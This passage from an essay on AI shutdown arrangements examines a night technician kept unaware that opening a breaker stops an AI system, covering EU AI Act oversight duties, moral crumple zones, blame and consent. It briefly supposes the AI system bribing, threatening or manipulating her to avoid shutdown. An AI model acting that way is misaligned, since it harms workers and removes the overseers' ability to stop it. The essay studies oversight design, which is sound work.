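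Even where the articles apply, an unwitting link almost certainly couldn't be the designated overseer. The technician doesn't know the AI system exists, so she can't understand its limitations or guard against relying on it too much. A company might argue that "appropriate and proportionate" allows less knowledge for a narrow task like opening a breaker. That could justify not telling her how the model works, but it is hard to see how it could justify hiding the model's existence. No court has had to decide the question, because the duties are not yet in force.

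The company could still use her as an extra safeguard. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so an informed engineer could be the overseer while the technician carried out the shutdown. But if the software fails and only the technician can reach the breaker, the engineer depends on her to stop the system, and neither article clearly requires anyone to train her.

Other parts of the Act offer her little. Employers must tell workers if they will be subject to a high-risk system at work, but the system on her row makes no decisions about her. A general duty to support staff's understanding of AI has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. It could arguably cover a contractor who helps to operate an AI system. But the European Union softened this duty in 2026, so companies must take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee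 that any individual reaches a particular level.

The Act addresses dependence between people in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no comparable rule for shutting a system down.

### Blame and consent

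The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what often happens after an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if that person had little control over events. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators believed a valve had closed because of a lamp that showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

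The night technician would be easy to blame. Her signature is in the log, she was the last to see the panel, and she had an instruction to follow. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". The technician has the physical means to prevent harm but lacks the knowledge to use them well. Elish's operators had at least part of that knowledge, since they knew they were running a reactor.

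People are usually responsible for something only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. This suggests judging her actions separately from their consequences. If she skipped the round and filled in the log, she broke a rule she knew about and lied, and her employer can fairly discipline her as it would anyone who neglected a pump alarm. It can't fairly hold her responsible for releasing a dangerous AI system, because she had no way to foresee that. If she read the lamp and sincerely judged that the pumps would cope, she deserves even less blame.

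It is fair to hold a worker to a rule like "open the breaker", because the rule is easy to understand and workers follow safety rules every day without being told the reasons. It is not fair to hold her responsible for stakes that her employer concealed. Ignorance can be a person's own fault, for instance if she threw the instructions away unread, but here the employer either created her ignorance or failed to correct it. The threat of severe blame wouldn't make her more careful either, since a penalty for failing in a duty can't influence someone who doesn't know she has the duty.

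Drill results are a poor basis for blame too. A score's statistical reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Buser and colleagues cite advice that it should be at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. Their screeners needed an average of 214 fake threats in half a year to reach 0.8, and 481 to reach 0.9. By the same formula, a score based on 12 would have a reliability of only about 0.2. If the technician fails one of her 12 yearly drills, her employer therefore learns very little about her, although it does learn something about the arrangement.

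Consent is a separate problem. An unwitting link never agreed to the risk that an AI system may bribe, threaten or manipulate her, or that she may later discover that her mistake contributed to a disaster. But an employer can obtain consent without revealing the secret, just as patients can consent to a blinded trial. When hiring her, it could say that some of her tasks protect against serious hazards it can't describe, that outsiders may try to interfere, and that it will run unannounced tests. The airport's screeners also knew that fake threats were used to monitor their work.

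She could then refuse the job, ask for more pay or accept it with some idea of the risk. In return, the employer should promise in writing not to blame her for consequences it chose to hide, and should record who made that choice and why. After a failure, investigators could then consider that person's role as well as the role of the person named in the log.
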